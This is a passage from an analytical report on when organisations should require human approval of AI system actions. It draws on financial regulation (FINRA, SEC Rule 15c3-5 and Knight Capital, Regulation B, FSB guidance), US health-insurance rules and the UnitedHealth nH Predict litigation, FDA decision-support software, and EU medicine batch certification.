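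Outsiders can also underrate harm. Harvard Magazine describes a scheme by researchers at the university's Berkman Klein Center that compares AI systems to medieval England's dogs, foxes and wolves. The magazine places New York's chatbot among the "Pomeranians", low-risk systems whose owners must still fix mistakes and compensate anyone harmed. But losing a job for reporting harassment is a serious harm, and New York's immunity rules make compensation from the city unlikely.

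This is a good argument against replacing exposure with a vague rating of harm. It doesn't justify leaving harm out.

### A fourth question

The obvious repair is to ask a fourth question about the same wrong output:

> Could the error seriously harm anyone, whether or not that person could make a claim?

The answer should state who could suffer, what they would lose, and whether they would find out in time to prevent it. "A waiter loses a tenth of her tips" is more useful than "medium", because a colleague can dispute it. Someone outside the team that runs the AI system should write or check the answer.

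If a single error could do serious, irreversible harm, such as an eviction or a missed treatment, the organisation can add the action to its veto list. For other errors, it can add any uncompensated loss to the exposure and apply the break-even test.

For the bank's refusal letters, if the bank has a one-in-ten chance of finding the fault, the average customer bears $31.50 of the $35. Adding this to the $85.50 gives $117, which is still below the break-even figure of $214, so the bank would review a sample. The review would also improve its chance of finding the fault.

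For MyCity, the difference is large. Suppose a restaurant owner acts on the wrong answer and takes a tenth of the tips of eight waiters, who each make $800 a week in tips. That comes to $640 a week, or about $33,000 a year. If one owner in a hundred acts on such an answer, the expected harm from each wrong answer is about $333. If one answer in ten is wrong and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors, a $6 check prevents about $23 of harm on average. These figures are invented, but even if the harm were a third as large, the check would save the public more than it costs.

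### Comparison with impact assessments

European law already requires some organisations to consider harm before they use a system. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, and Article 27 of the AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment.

| | GDPR Article 35 | AI Act Article 27 | The fourth question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Uses of personal data that are likely to create a high risk for people | Most listed high-risk systems, if a public body or a private provider of public services uses them; also credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance | Any AI action |
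| Whose harm counts | Mainly people whose data the organisation uses | People and groups that the system is likely to affect | Anyone |
| When | Before the organisation starts using the data | Before first use, with later updates | Before the organisation sets the approval rule |
| What follows | Measures to reduce the risk | A plan for oversight and complaints, and notice to the authority | A decision on whether a person must approve the action |

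The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things for an assessment to describe, including the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for human oversight. An organisation that has done this properly has most of the material for the fourth question. But the assessment covers a whole system, and the organisation can describe its oversight without deciding which outputs need approval.

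Neither duty would clearly have caught the advice on tips, even if EU law had applied in New York. The chatbot could misstate employment law without using personal data, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not obviously include a service that explains regulations to businesses. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by digital rights groups, warns that most organisations concentrate on data security in their data protection assessments, although automation or non-personal data can also harm people's rights.

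The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let organisations reuse parts of a data protection assessment in the newer, wider assessment. EDRi, which opposed the amendments, accepts that this can avoid duplication but fears that some organisations will skip the wider assessment. An organisation could reduce that risk by answering the fourth question separately for anyone whose data it doesn't hold.

### What the fourth question does not solve

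The fourth question covers people who don't know about an error, can't afford to sue, or have no claim because of immunity or a contract, as well as people who aren't customers. It can miss small losses, because losing $35 doesn't seriously harm most people. The bank should therefore also estimate the total loss for everyone a fault could affect. The question also doesn't stop the bank from requiring approval too often, so the bank still needs the separate allowance for delay.

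Organisations still have an incentive to underrate harm, because they pay for the check while people outside them receive much of the benefit. An honest written answer can also increase an organisation's legal exposure, because a claimant's lawyer could use it as evidence, much like an approval log. Article 27 counters the incentive a little by requiring organisations to send their results to a public authority.

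New York City's experience suggests that such duties need enforcement. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that state auditors found unresolved complaints, incomplete documentation and error-prone audits in the city's enforcement. Smart Cities Dive reports that an August 2026 state audit found the technology office had still not finished its requirements for approving the city's own AI tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

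## How banks and securities firms decide

Financial regulators set approval rules long before firms had AI agents. They usually chose a different check for each type of action, such as publishing an advertisement, placing a trading order or refusing a loan. The choice depended largely on how fast the action happens, how many people a mistake can affect, and who is likely to notice the mistake.

### Messages to more than 25 investors

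Before a US brokerage firm can advertise a fund, a registered principal (a manager qualified to supervise that kind of business) must approve the advertisement. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* applies this requirement to "retail communications", which are written messages that reach more than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days. A message that reaches 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm must supervise, but a principal doesn't have to approve each message before an employee sends it.

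The 25-person threshold reflects how many people a single mistake can mislead. That number affects the cost of remediation and the chance that many investors sue together, but it doesn't measure how much each investor could lose. A newsletter promoting a $20 service to 30 clients needs approval, while a letter advising one client to move $500,000 of retirement savings does not under this rule, although other rules govern the advice.

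A principal doesn't have to approve a retail communication that makes no financial or investment recommendation and doesn't promote the firm's products or services, such as a notice that the office will close early. Posts in an interactive online forum are also exempt from this approval. The firm can supervise both the way it supervises correspondence.

A chatbot's messages can be retail communications or correspondence. Suppose a brokerage's chatbot recommends an index fund to 40 customers in a month. If it gives them all the same preset answer, that answer is a retail communication, and a principal must approve it before the chatbot first uses it. If it writes a new answer for each customer, each one may count as correspondence. The rule's definitions don't specify when slightly different answers with the same recommendation count as one communication, and a cautious firm would treat them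 as one.

The distinction made more sense when people wrote all the correspondence, because an employee could write only so many letters before someone noticed a mistake. A chatbot can repeat a mistake in 10,000 individual messages in a day. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) acknowledges that firms find prior approval hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because of their speed and volume.

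Preset wording is much cheaper to approve because a principal approves it once, and the firm then only has to make sure that the chatbot doesn't change it. If the principal spends $100 worth of time on an answer that the chatbot uses 10,000 times, approval costs one cent per use.

FINRA's reviews offer some evidence of how well approval works. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one before the firm files it. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA reviewed 172,898 communications that firms filed after first using them, and found that 10 per cent broke its standards. Principals had therefore presumably approved about 17,000 defective communications. Among 1,295 filings from firms in their first year, 69 per cent broke the standards.

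These figures don't show what share of faulty drafts principals caught, because nobody counted the drafts they rejected. They also count minor omissions together with serious falsehoods. The high share among new firms suggests that a reviewer's experience matters, though new firms probably also write worse drafts.

In July 2026 FINRA proposed to let each firm decide which categories of retail communication need approval before use. The firm would have to consider eight factors, including how complex the product is, how qualified the person who prepared the message is, whether the message makes a recommendation, and any history of problems. A firm that exempted some messages would have to train its staff, monitor what they send and keep evidence that it had done so. Comments closed on 11 September 2026, so a firm should check which version of the rule is in force.

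The proposed factors mix the probability of an error with its seriousness. None of them directly concerns the cost of correcting an error, which a firm could estimate using the three questions. FINRA does not expect any material loss of investor protection, because the standards for what firms may write would stay the same. But its reviews found many defective messages even with mandatory approval, so before dropping approval for a category of messages, a firm should measure how often principals reject them.

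### Automatic limits on trading orders

People cannot approve each order in advance when a computer sends thousands a second, so the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, relies mainly on automatic limits. As a law firm's alert on Mondaq explains, a broker with direct access to the market must have controls for erroneous and duplicate orders, and for orders that would take it past pre-set limits on total credit and capital.

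The rule became well known because of Knight Capital, a large US brokerage firm. In 2012 Knight updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no second technician checked. The old code on that server was meant to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but Knight had since moved the function that stopped the orders and never retested it.

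On 1 August 2012, customers' orders activated the old code. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. This left Knight with billions of dollars of positions it had not meant to take. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts Knight's losses at more than $460 million, which brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

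People had several chances to stop the trading. The SEC found that Knight's system sent employees 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, employees saw the positions building up on a monitoring screen, but Knight hadn't connected the screen to anything that would stop the orders. While trying to fix the fault, employees removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

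The system made about 1,500 trades a second. If an employee had taken ten seconds to approve each trade, approving them all would have taken more than 11,000 hours. At the average rate of loss, a limit that stopped the system after one minute would have kept the loss to about $10 million. The lessons in the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* include using controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

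Human approval would have been practical one step earlier, when the technician installed the software. A second technician could have compared the code on the servers in a few minutes. At $100 per check, preventing one such loss in 4.6 million installations would have covered the cost. An organisation that can't approve each action of a fast AI agent can still require approval for changes to the model, its instructions or its access.

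The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so an estimate based only on penalties would have missed nearly all the cost. The rule also covers losses that the broker doesn't bear. Seward & Kissel, another law firm, quotes the rule's aims as protecting other market participants and the stability of the financial system, as well as the broker's own finances. In that respect the rule is closer to the fourth question, about harm to anyone, than to exposure.

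### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, the US rule against discrimination in lending, lets software refuse a loan without a person's involvement. It also sets conditions that a statistical credit-scoring system must meet. But the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or explain that the applicant can ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach the required score is not enough.

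This approach relies on applicants to find some of the errors. Suppose a lender's software confuses an applicant with someone of the same name who has defaulted on a loan. The applicant can see the mistake and object if the rejection letter gives the default as the reason, but may never find out if it only mentions a low score. Giving a specific reason therefore means that someone notices the error sooner and it affects fewer people.

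The lender's largest exposure under Regulation B is litigation. Applicants can recover their losses plus punitive damages, which are capped at $10,000 in an individual case and, in a class action, at the lesser of $500,000 or 1 per cent of the lender's net worth. The regulation excuses a mechanical, electronic or clerical error in a notice if the lender had reasonable procedures to avoid it and corrects it once discovered. It is debatable whether a reason invented by a language model counts as such an error, but a lender that never checked its letters would struggle to argue that it does.

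An employee who approves refusals can easily overlook a wrong reason in the letter. If the applicant has too much debt, the employee may agree with the refusal and accept a letter that gives a short credit history as the reason. The check has to compare the letter with the factors the scoring system used. Software can make that comparison for every letter if the scoring system records its main factors and the letter uses preset wording for each.

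### What regulators expect for AI agents

Recent guidance on AI mostly leaves firms to decide which actions need approval. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, for example, suggests that firms using AI agents consider where people should be in the loop, how to track the agents' actions and how to restrict them, but it doesn't list actions that need approval. Its section *Communications with the Public* restates the existing standards, which apply whether a person or a machine writes the message.

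The US banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a 2011 version that banks had used to govern their statistical models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC, the regulator of national banks, describes as "novel and rapidly evolving" in its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

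A bank's statistical credit-scoring model can therefore fall under the guidance while the agent that writes its refusal letters does not. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, by the founder of a company that sells controls for AI agents, cites a footnote saying that a bank's general risk management should still determine the controls for excluded systems like this agent. The agencies also promised to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In July 2026, GOLDAi's paper described that request as still forthcoming.

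The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks, has guidelines on AI risk management and a separate framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. Pan describes both in The Business Times. Under the guidelines, firms should match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. The framework has more detail on how firms can authorise an agent's actions, record them and pass them to a person.

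By this account, MAS explains how to run an approval process but leaves the firm to decide which actions go through it. Pan's own examples of cases that may deserve human judgement include suspected fraud, a rejected loan and a large transfer to a new recipient. He also reports asking a senior leader at a global bank whether an agent's permissions could change in real time as conditions changed. The leader replied that the question was difficult and needed more analysis.

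The most detailed of the new documents is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The report contains 12 practices, and the FSB took comments on it until 22 July. The FSB describes the practices as a menu and does not intend them as an international standard.

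For AI agents, the FSB suggests that firms define which actions to prohibit and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original task. It also suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value, and that firms keep agents from using payment systems directly. It doesn't specify that value or define "high-risk", so firms have to decide both themselves.

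The FSB says people cannot realistically watch every decision as firms use more agents, because an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. It adds that some actions may be difficult or impossible to undo. The FSB also warns against assuming that a person's involvement makes oversight effective, and suggests that firms investigate reviewers who always approve what an agent recommends.

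In one of its case studies, an insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. The insurer's AI system now drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds, down from one to three days, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. The 45 seconds almost certainly don't include that review, so the staff time saved depends on how carefully the underwriters read.

In another case study, an agent proposes rules for detecting fraud. GOLDAi's response highlights this case because the bank's analysts approve every rule before the bank uses it. Like the principal who approves a preset answer, the analysts approve a rule for repeated use and don't have to approve each transaction it flags.

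GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the FSB not to let the practices and case studies in its report become prescriptive requirements. GFMA's members have a financial interest in avoiding stricter rules, but it is also true that a single threshold would suit few firms. Shankar S, in *Response to Consultation*, objects that a firm could adopt all 12 practices and still be unable to show that anyone had properly overseen a particular decision. He wants firms to define what evidence would justify relying on AI for each important use.

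| Document | Does it name actions that a person must approve? | Who decides which actions need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's Rule 2210 | Yes, most retail communications | FINRA |
| FINRA's proposed replacement | No, it lists factors to consider | The firm |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | No | The firm, apart from existing rules |
| US guidance on model risk | No, and it excludes generative and agentic AI | The bank |
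| Singapore's guidelines and framework | Not in Pan's description | Apparently the firm |
| The FSB's consultation report | It suggests types of action, such as large transactions, but no amounts | The firm |

### Testing a published list of triggers

FSI-AgentGov's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Trigger Definitions* (2026) is an unofficial specification for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's software. It requires a person to review any transaction above $25,000, wire transfer, credit recommendation or change of account ownership before the agent proceeds. It also requires human review of an answer if the agent's confidence is below 0.7, and requires the answer to be blocked if confidence is below 0.5.

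A firm would have to choose among several dollar limits before using the list. Besides the $25,000 limit, the specification sets limits of $10,000 for agents that a team shares, $5,000 for customer-facing agents and $1,000 for agents that carry out pre-approved actions. It gives no reasons for any of these amounts. The list dates from January 2026 and cites the 2011 guidance on model risk, which the banking agencies replaced in April 2026.

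**The $25,000 limit.** The size of a payment matters mainly for remediation, and even there the bank's exposure is only the part of a wrong payment it would fail to recover. Suppose checking a payment costs $6, 1 per cent of payments are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those. Approval then breaks even at an exposure of $750. The table shows the payment size at which approval starts to pay for itself, using invented recovery rates and ignoring other costs.

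| Type of payment | Share of a wrong payment that the bank loses | Approval pays for itself above |
|---|---|---|
| To an account at another bank | 80 per cent | $938 |
| To another customer of the same bank | 10 per cent | $7,500 |
| Between one customer's own accounts | 1 per cent | $75,000 |

A single $25,000 limit is far too high for the first type of payment and too low for the last. It would be right if the bank lost 3 per cent of each wrong payment. The separate trigger for wire transfers partly corrects this, because wires are usually hard to recover, but that trigger would also require approval for a $50 wire.

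The other two questions depend even less on the amount, since a misaddressed letter or a wrongly refused refund can create exposure without any payment. Like the purchasing agent's cap, the list sets no limit on the total, so an agent could move $2 million in 100 payments of $20,000 without reaching the trigger. Rule 15c3-5 addresses this by requiring brokers to limit total credit and capital as well as individual orders.

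**The confidence limit of 0.7** is right only if an error costs about 3.3 times as much as a check, according to the formula in *Act or Escalate?*. With a $6 check, that is a $20 error. For a refusal letter, which has an exposure of $360, the formula gave a threshold of 98.3 per cent. If the agent is 75 per cent confident in a letter, and that figure is accurate, the letter would go out unchecked under the 0.7 limit, which saves $6 but carries an expected loss of $90.

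The specification uses a stricter minimum of 0.85 for agents that carry out pre-approved actions, but that minimum is right only when an error costs about $40. Shankar S adds that if many banks use the same underlying model and it becomes overconfident, their triggers could all fail at the same time. He recommends testing whether the trigger, the reviewer's information and the power to stop the system are each independent of the AI.

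Other items on the list would probably cover the refusal letters, because compliance staff must review any customer complaint and conversations about fee waivers call for confirmation. In the bank's inventory, 400 of the 500 daily messages are fee disputes, so about 80 per cent of conversations would need a person, whereas FSI-AgentGov sets a target of less than 10 per cent. A bank could meet that target only by ignoring its own triggers or by using the agent mainly for other work.

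The specification also sets a target for reviewers to approve more than 90 per cent of what they see. If 15 per cent of an agent's recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who caught every error would miss the target, while one who approved everything would meet it. A bank should record the approval rate but shouldn't reward reviewers for keeping it high. An unusual rate can indicate a problem with either the agent or the reviewer.

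## How health insurers, hospitals and drug makers decide

While many of the financial rules depend on an action's size or reach, US health insurance rules depend more on whether the decision approves or refuses treatment. Software can often approve a treatment without anyone reading the request, but a clinician has to make any decision to refuse it as medically unnecessary. The rules for hospital software depend partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. For drug makers, EU law requires a named expert to certify every batch of a medicine.

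### Approving care and refusing it

Under *California SB 1120* (2024), which has applied since January 2025, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may refuse care on those grounds. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

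The statute lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve a request and doesn't expressly forbid software to do the same. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which could support a stricter reading, but that sentence refers back to the provision on refusals. It would also be odd to let a clerk approve a request but not software.

The ban on delay means that an insurer needs enough clinicians to handle every request its software doesn't approve. The statute's time limits are generally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. If the software approves 800 of 1,000 requests at once and sends the other 200 to clinicians who take three weeks, the insurer breaks those limits even though the software has refused nothing. A written refusal to the patient's doctor must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, and the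 regulator can impose a penalty for each failure to comply.

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans under contract with Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Federal law displaces many state rules for these plans, but a similar federal rule applies to them. According to *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations*, a summary by the law firm Whiteford, a physician or other appropriate professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. This review is human approval because it must happen before the insurer issues the decision.

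In a February 2024 memo, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, confirmed that insurers may use algorithms to help decide what to cover, as long as they base each decision on the individual patient. Software may predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but the insurer can't end the care based on that prediction alone. *CMS Addresses Use of AI in Medicare Advantage Plans*, a notice from the association of US medical schools (AAMC), gives hospital admissions as another example. An insurer may not use AI to decide whether to cover an admission without considering factors specific to the patient.

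Since 1 July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has required an insurer's medical director to individually review a claim or a request for prior authorisation before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The rule covers recommendations from software and nurses alike, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its tool is too simple to count as AI.

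### Why refusals get the clinician

Reporting duties explain little of this asymmetry, because an insurer seldom has to report a single wrong approval or refusal. Litigation and remediation explain more. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses the price of the scan, and the patient has no reason to sue. If it wrongly refuses the scan, the patient may sue, and if a tumour went untreated, no payment can undo the delay. A refusal also overrides a doctor who has usually seen the patient, whereas an approval agrees with that doctor, so a clinician has in effect already checked it.

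An invented example shows how far the break-even test supports the rule. Suppose the scan costs $900, a clinician's review costs $60, 2 per cent of the software's approvals are wrong, and clinicians catch 70 per cent of those errors. Reviewing every approval then breaks even only if each wrong approval costs the insurer $4,286. It costs the insurer only $900, so the insurer should let the software approve scans and have clinicians review a sample.

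Now suppose one refusal in ten is wrong, so reviewing refusals breaks even at $857 per wrong refusal. Suppose also that a patient who contests a wrong refusal costs the insurer $5,000, including the scan. If every wrongly refused patient contests, each wrong refusal costs $4,100 more than the $900 scan would have, and review easily pays for itself. But if only one in ten contests, the insurer expects to pay $500 for each wrong refusal, $400 less than the scan would have cost.

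This is a good reason for legislators not to leave the choice to insurers. An insurer that also asked the fourth question, about serious harm to anyone, would have a reason to review refusals even if few patients contested them.

Wrong approvals can do harm, because an unnecessary operation carries medical risks and unnecessary care raises everyone's premiums. An insurer can deal with this by keeping risky procedures out of automatic approval, which neither California's statute nor the Medicare rules prevent.

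Doctors can also formally comply with the rules by signing refusals without reading them, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did when denying claims in bulk.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken went into a Wisconsin hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. His Medicare Advantage insurer, part of UnitedHealth, later refused to cover further care and acknowledges that it did not pay for the services he received afterwards. His estate and other patients or their representatives are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota, and they want to represent everyone in the same position.

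The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used a naviHealth tool called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. According to the complaint, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, predicts how long the patient will need care, and sets a target discharge date. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying on that basis, even when the patient's own doctors disagreed.

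They also allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, reviewers would have had very little discretion to depart from the tool's prediction, though they would have had more if it applied to an average over many patients.

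Two of the complaint's figures have become well known, but both are poorly supported. The patients allege that more than 90 per cent of refusals are reversed on appeal, and treat this as the tool's error rate. They say this "upon information and belief", meaning that they don't claim to know it first-hand. They also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, citing a brief by KFF, a health policy research organisation. That brief covers the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, which sell a different kind of coverage from Medicare Advantage.

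Even if both figures were right, they would not give an error rate. Out of 100,000 refusals, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, and nobody would have examined the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent. The appeals show only that at least 0.18 per cent of the refusals were wrong. An insurer that wants to know its error rate needs clinicians to recheck a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody contested.

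UnitedHealth denies all these allegations. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company said that only medical directors make coverage decisions, in line with Medicare's criteria.

In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. These included unfair and deceptive insurance practices and unfair competition, according to *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, an account by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. The judge's reason, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), was that UnitedHealth's coverage documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so a court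 could consider whether the company had followed those documents without ruling on Medicare's standards.

The surviving claims depend on a sentence that UnitedHealth itself wrote. Any organisation that tells customers that a person will decide has created a duty of human approval, even if no statute requires it. If the bank's account agreement promises that "a specialist reviews every dispute", the bank may break the contract each time its AI agent refuses a refund without that review, even when the refusal is correct. The bank's lawyers should look for such promises before they answer the litigation question.

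The same order, dated 9 March 2026, gave the patients much of the evidence they had asked for. UnitedHealth must hand over its internal AI board's review of nH Predict, along with documents on how the tool works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, but it does not have to produce the source code. It must also produce performance and pay records for medical directors and for the coordinators who recommend care. An organisation's targets for its reviewers can therefore become evidence against it, as an approval log can.

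The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but other changes in the company's practices could have contributed. The court cited the report only to decide which documents were relevant, and it expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

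The possible damages have since grown. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients argue that everyone in the proposed class overpaid for insurance because UnitedHealth did not provide the human decisions it had promised. To use invented numbers, if a court accepted this and found that a million members had each overpaid by $20, UnitedHealth would owe $20 million, however few refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

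On 1 September 2026 the court allowed the company to amend its answer, and the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the patients' deadline for naming expert witnesses to 14 October. The company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September. At that point, the court had not certified a class, and nobody had proved or disproved the allegations about the tool.

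### Hospital software that a clinician can check

Hospitals use software that suggests diagnoses, warns of drug interactions or recommends doses. The FDA regulates some of these products as medical devices, and a statute of 2016 exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

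- it does not analyse medical images or certain medical signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records;
- it supports or advises a health professional;
- it enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic and shows the patient's weight, the latest kidney test and the guideline it applied. A doctor can check the recommendation against all three and disagree with it. Another program reports an 83 per cent risk of a dangerous infection within the hour, without showing which facts produced the number. The doctor can accept or ignore the warning but can't check it, so the program would probably fail the fourth criterion.

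National Law Review reports that the FDA's 2026 guidance removed most of the language that automatically denied the exemption to software for urgent decisions. The FDA will instead consider urgency and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can really review the advice. It has also relaxed its treatment of software that offers only one recommendation. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

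The exemption gives developers a reason to leave the decision to a doctor and explain the software's advice, since doing so can keep the software from being regulated as a device. National Law Review advises developers who want to stay outside the device rules to invest in labels and screens that support independent judgement. This incentive is useful because a doctor who can see the kidney test is more likely to catch a wrong dose.

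The fourth criterion concerns whether the developer intends the software to let doctors review its advice, not how often they do so. The software may still qualify if every doctor in a hospital clicks "accept" within two seconds.

The developer doesn't pay for doctors to review its product's recommendations. If doctors receive a million recommendations a year from one product and spend 30 seconds checking each, the review takes about 8,300 hours and costs their hospitals $1.25 million at $150 an hour. The doctors may also take on liability for errors they miss. Software outside the device rules is also exempt from reporting device malfunctions, so a design that relies on doctors to catch errors can leave the FDA with less information about the errors they miss.

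Software can be regulated as a medical device even when a human reviews its output. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays is a device even if a radiologist checks every image, because it analyses medical images. The device rules also don't always require a reviewer. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. The FDA relied on testing before sale instead of a doctor's review of each result. In the trial that supported the decision, the software correctly identified 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease.

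A hospital therefore can't use the FDA's classification as its approval rule. The classification determines the developer's duties, but the hospital still has to decide which recommendations need a clinician's approval. It should measure how long that review takes before assuming that anyone will do it.

### Generative AI in medical devices

The FDA has not yet decided how to treat devices that use generative AI, which can answer the same question differently each time. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The law firm Hall Render stresses in its summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

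The paper's approach to risk closely resembles the first step of the three-question test. The FDA would rate each function on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of a purely informational output and prescribing medication as an example of fully autonomous action. A risk score could therefore face lighter oversight than a prescription, even if the same model produced both.

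The FDA also suggests that software for patients may need stronger controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake. In the break-even formula, patients have a lower catch rate than clinicians. An organisation that counts "the user can always check" as a safeguard should ask whether its own customers would recognise a mistake. Few bank customers, for example, know the fee schedule well enough to spot a wrong refusal.

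According to Crowell & Moring, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would resemble a move from approval to sample review, and the monitoring would come too late for the first patient seriously harmed. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, including some on AI agents.

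### Certification by a Qualified Person

A medicine can't go on sale in the EU until a Qualified Person has certified the batch it came from. Directive 2001/83/EC requires every manufacturer to have at least one. A Qualified Person normally has a university degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related subject, and at least two years of practical experience. They record in a register that the batch complies with the law and the product's licence, and the manufacturer must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years. A member state can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties.

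Under Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the Qualified Person must certify the batch themselves, but other people can carry out the tests and compile the records. The Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality system if they have good reason to trust it. If something unexpected happened during production, they may certify the batch only if it meets its registered specifications and an assessment has found that any effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

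The answers to all three questions favour approval here. A manufacturer that releases a contaminated batch has to inform the authorities, may face claims from many patients, and must recall packs that pharmacies have already sold. Approval also costs less than a tenth of a cent per tablet if a Qualified Person spends four hours, at €100 an hour, certifying a batch of 500,000 tablets.

This works because one controlled process makes all the tablets, so samples and production records reveal a lot about the untested ones. It works less well if the records are wrong. Suppose a language model summarises a 300-page batch record and leaves out a 40-minute failure of a cooling unit. The Qualified Person could read the summary carefully, find nothing wrong and sign, which would identify who is responsible but wouldn't alert them to the omission.

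### The draft of Annex 22

The EU is writing rules for AI in the steps before the signature. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors, drafted a new Annex 22 to the manufacturing guide, and the European Commission consulted on it from July to October 2025. The draft on the PIC/S website covers models in "critical applications", which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It applies only to static models, which don't keep learning during use.

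Under the draft, if a manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must keep records of that person's work and may have to check every output. The manufacturer can therefore pay once for more testing or continuously for review. If more thorough testing costs €50,000 and a person's check costs €2 for each of 200 outputs a day, the testing pays for itself after 125 days. Testing is the better choice for a model that a factory will use for years, as long as the test data resemble the data the model will process in production.

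The dispute is over generative AI. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* explains that the draft would keep generative AI and large language models out of critical applications, even when a person checks their output. A summary on which a Qualified Person bases a release decision would probably count as critical. Many respondents to the consultation objected to banning a technology by name. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026), they preferred rules based on how critical the task is and how the manufacturer intends to use the model. EMA is reassessing the ban and scheduled a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

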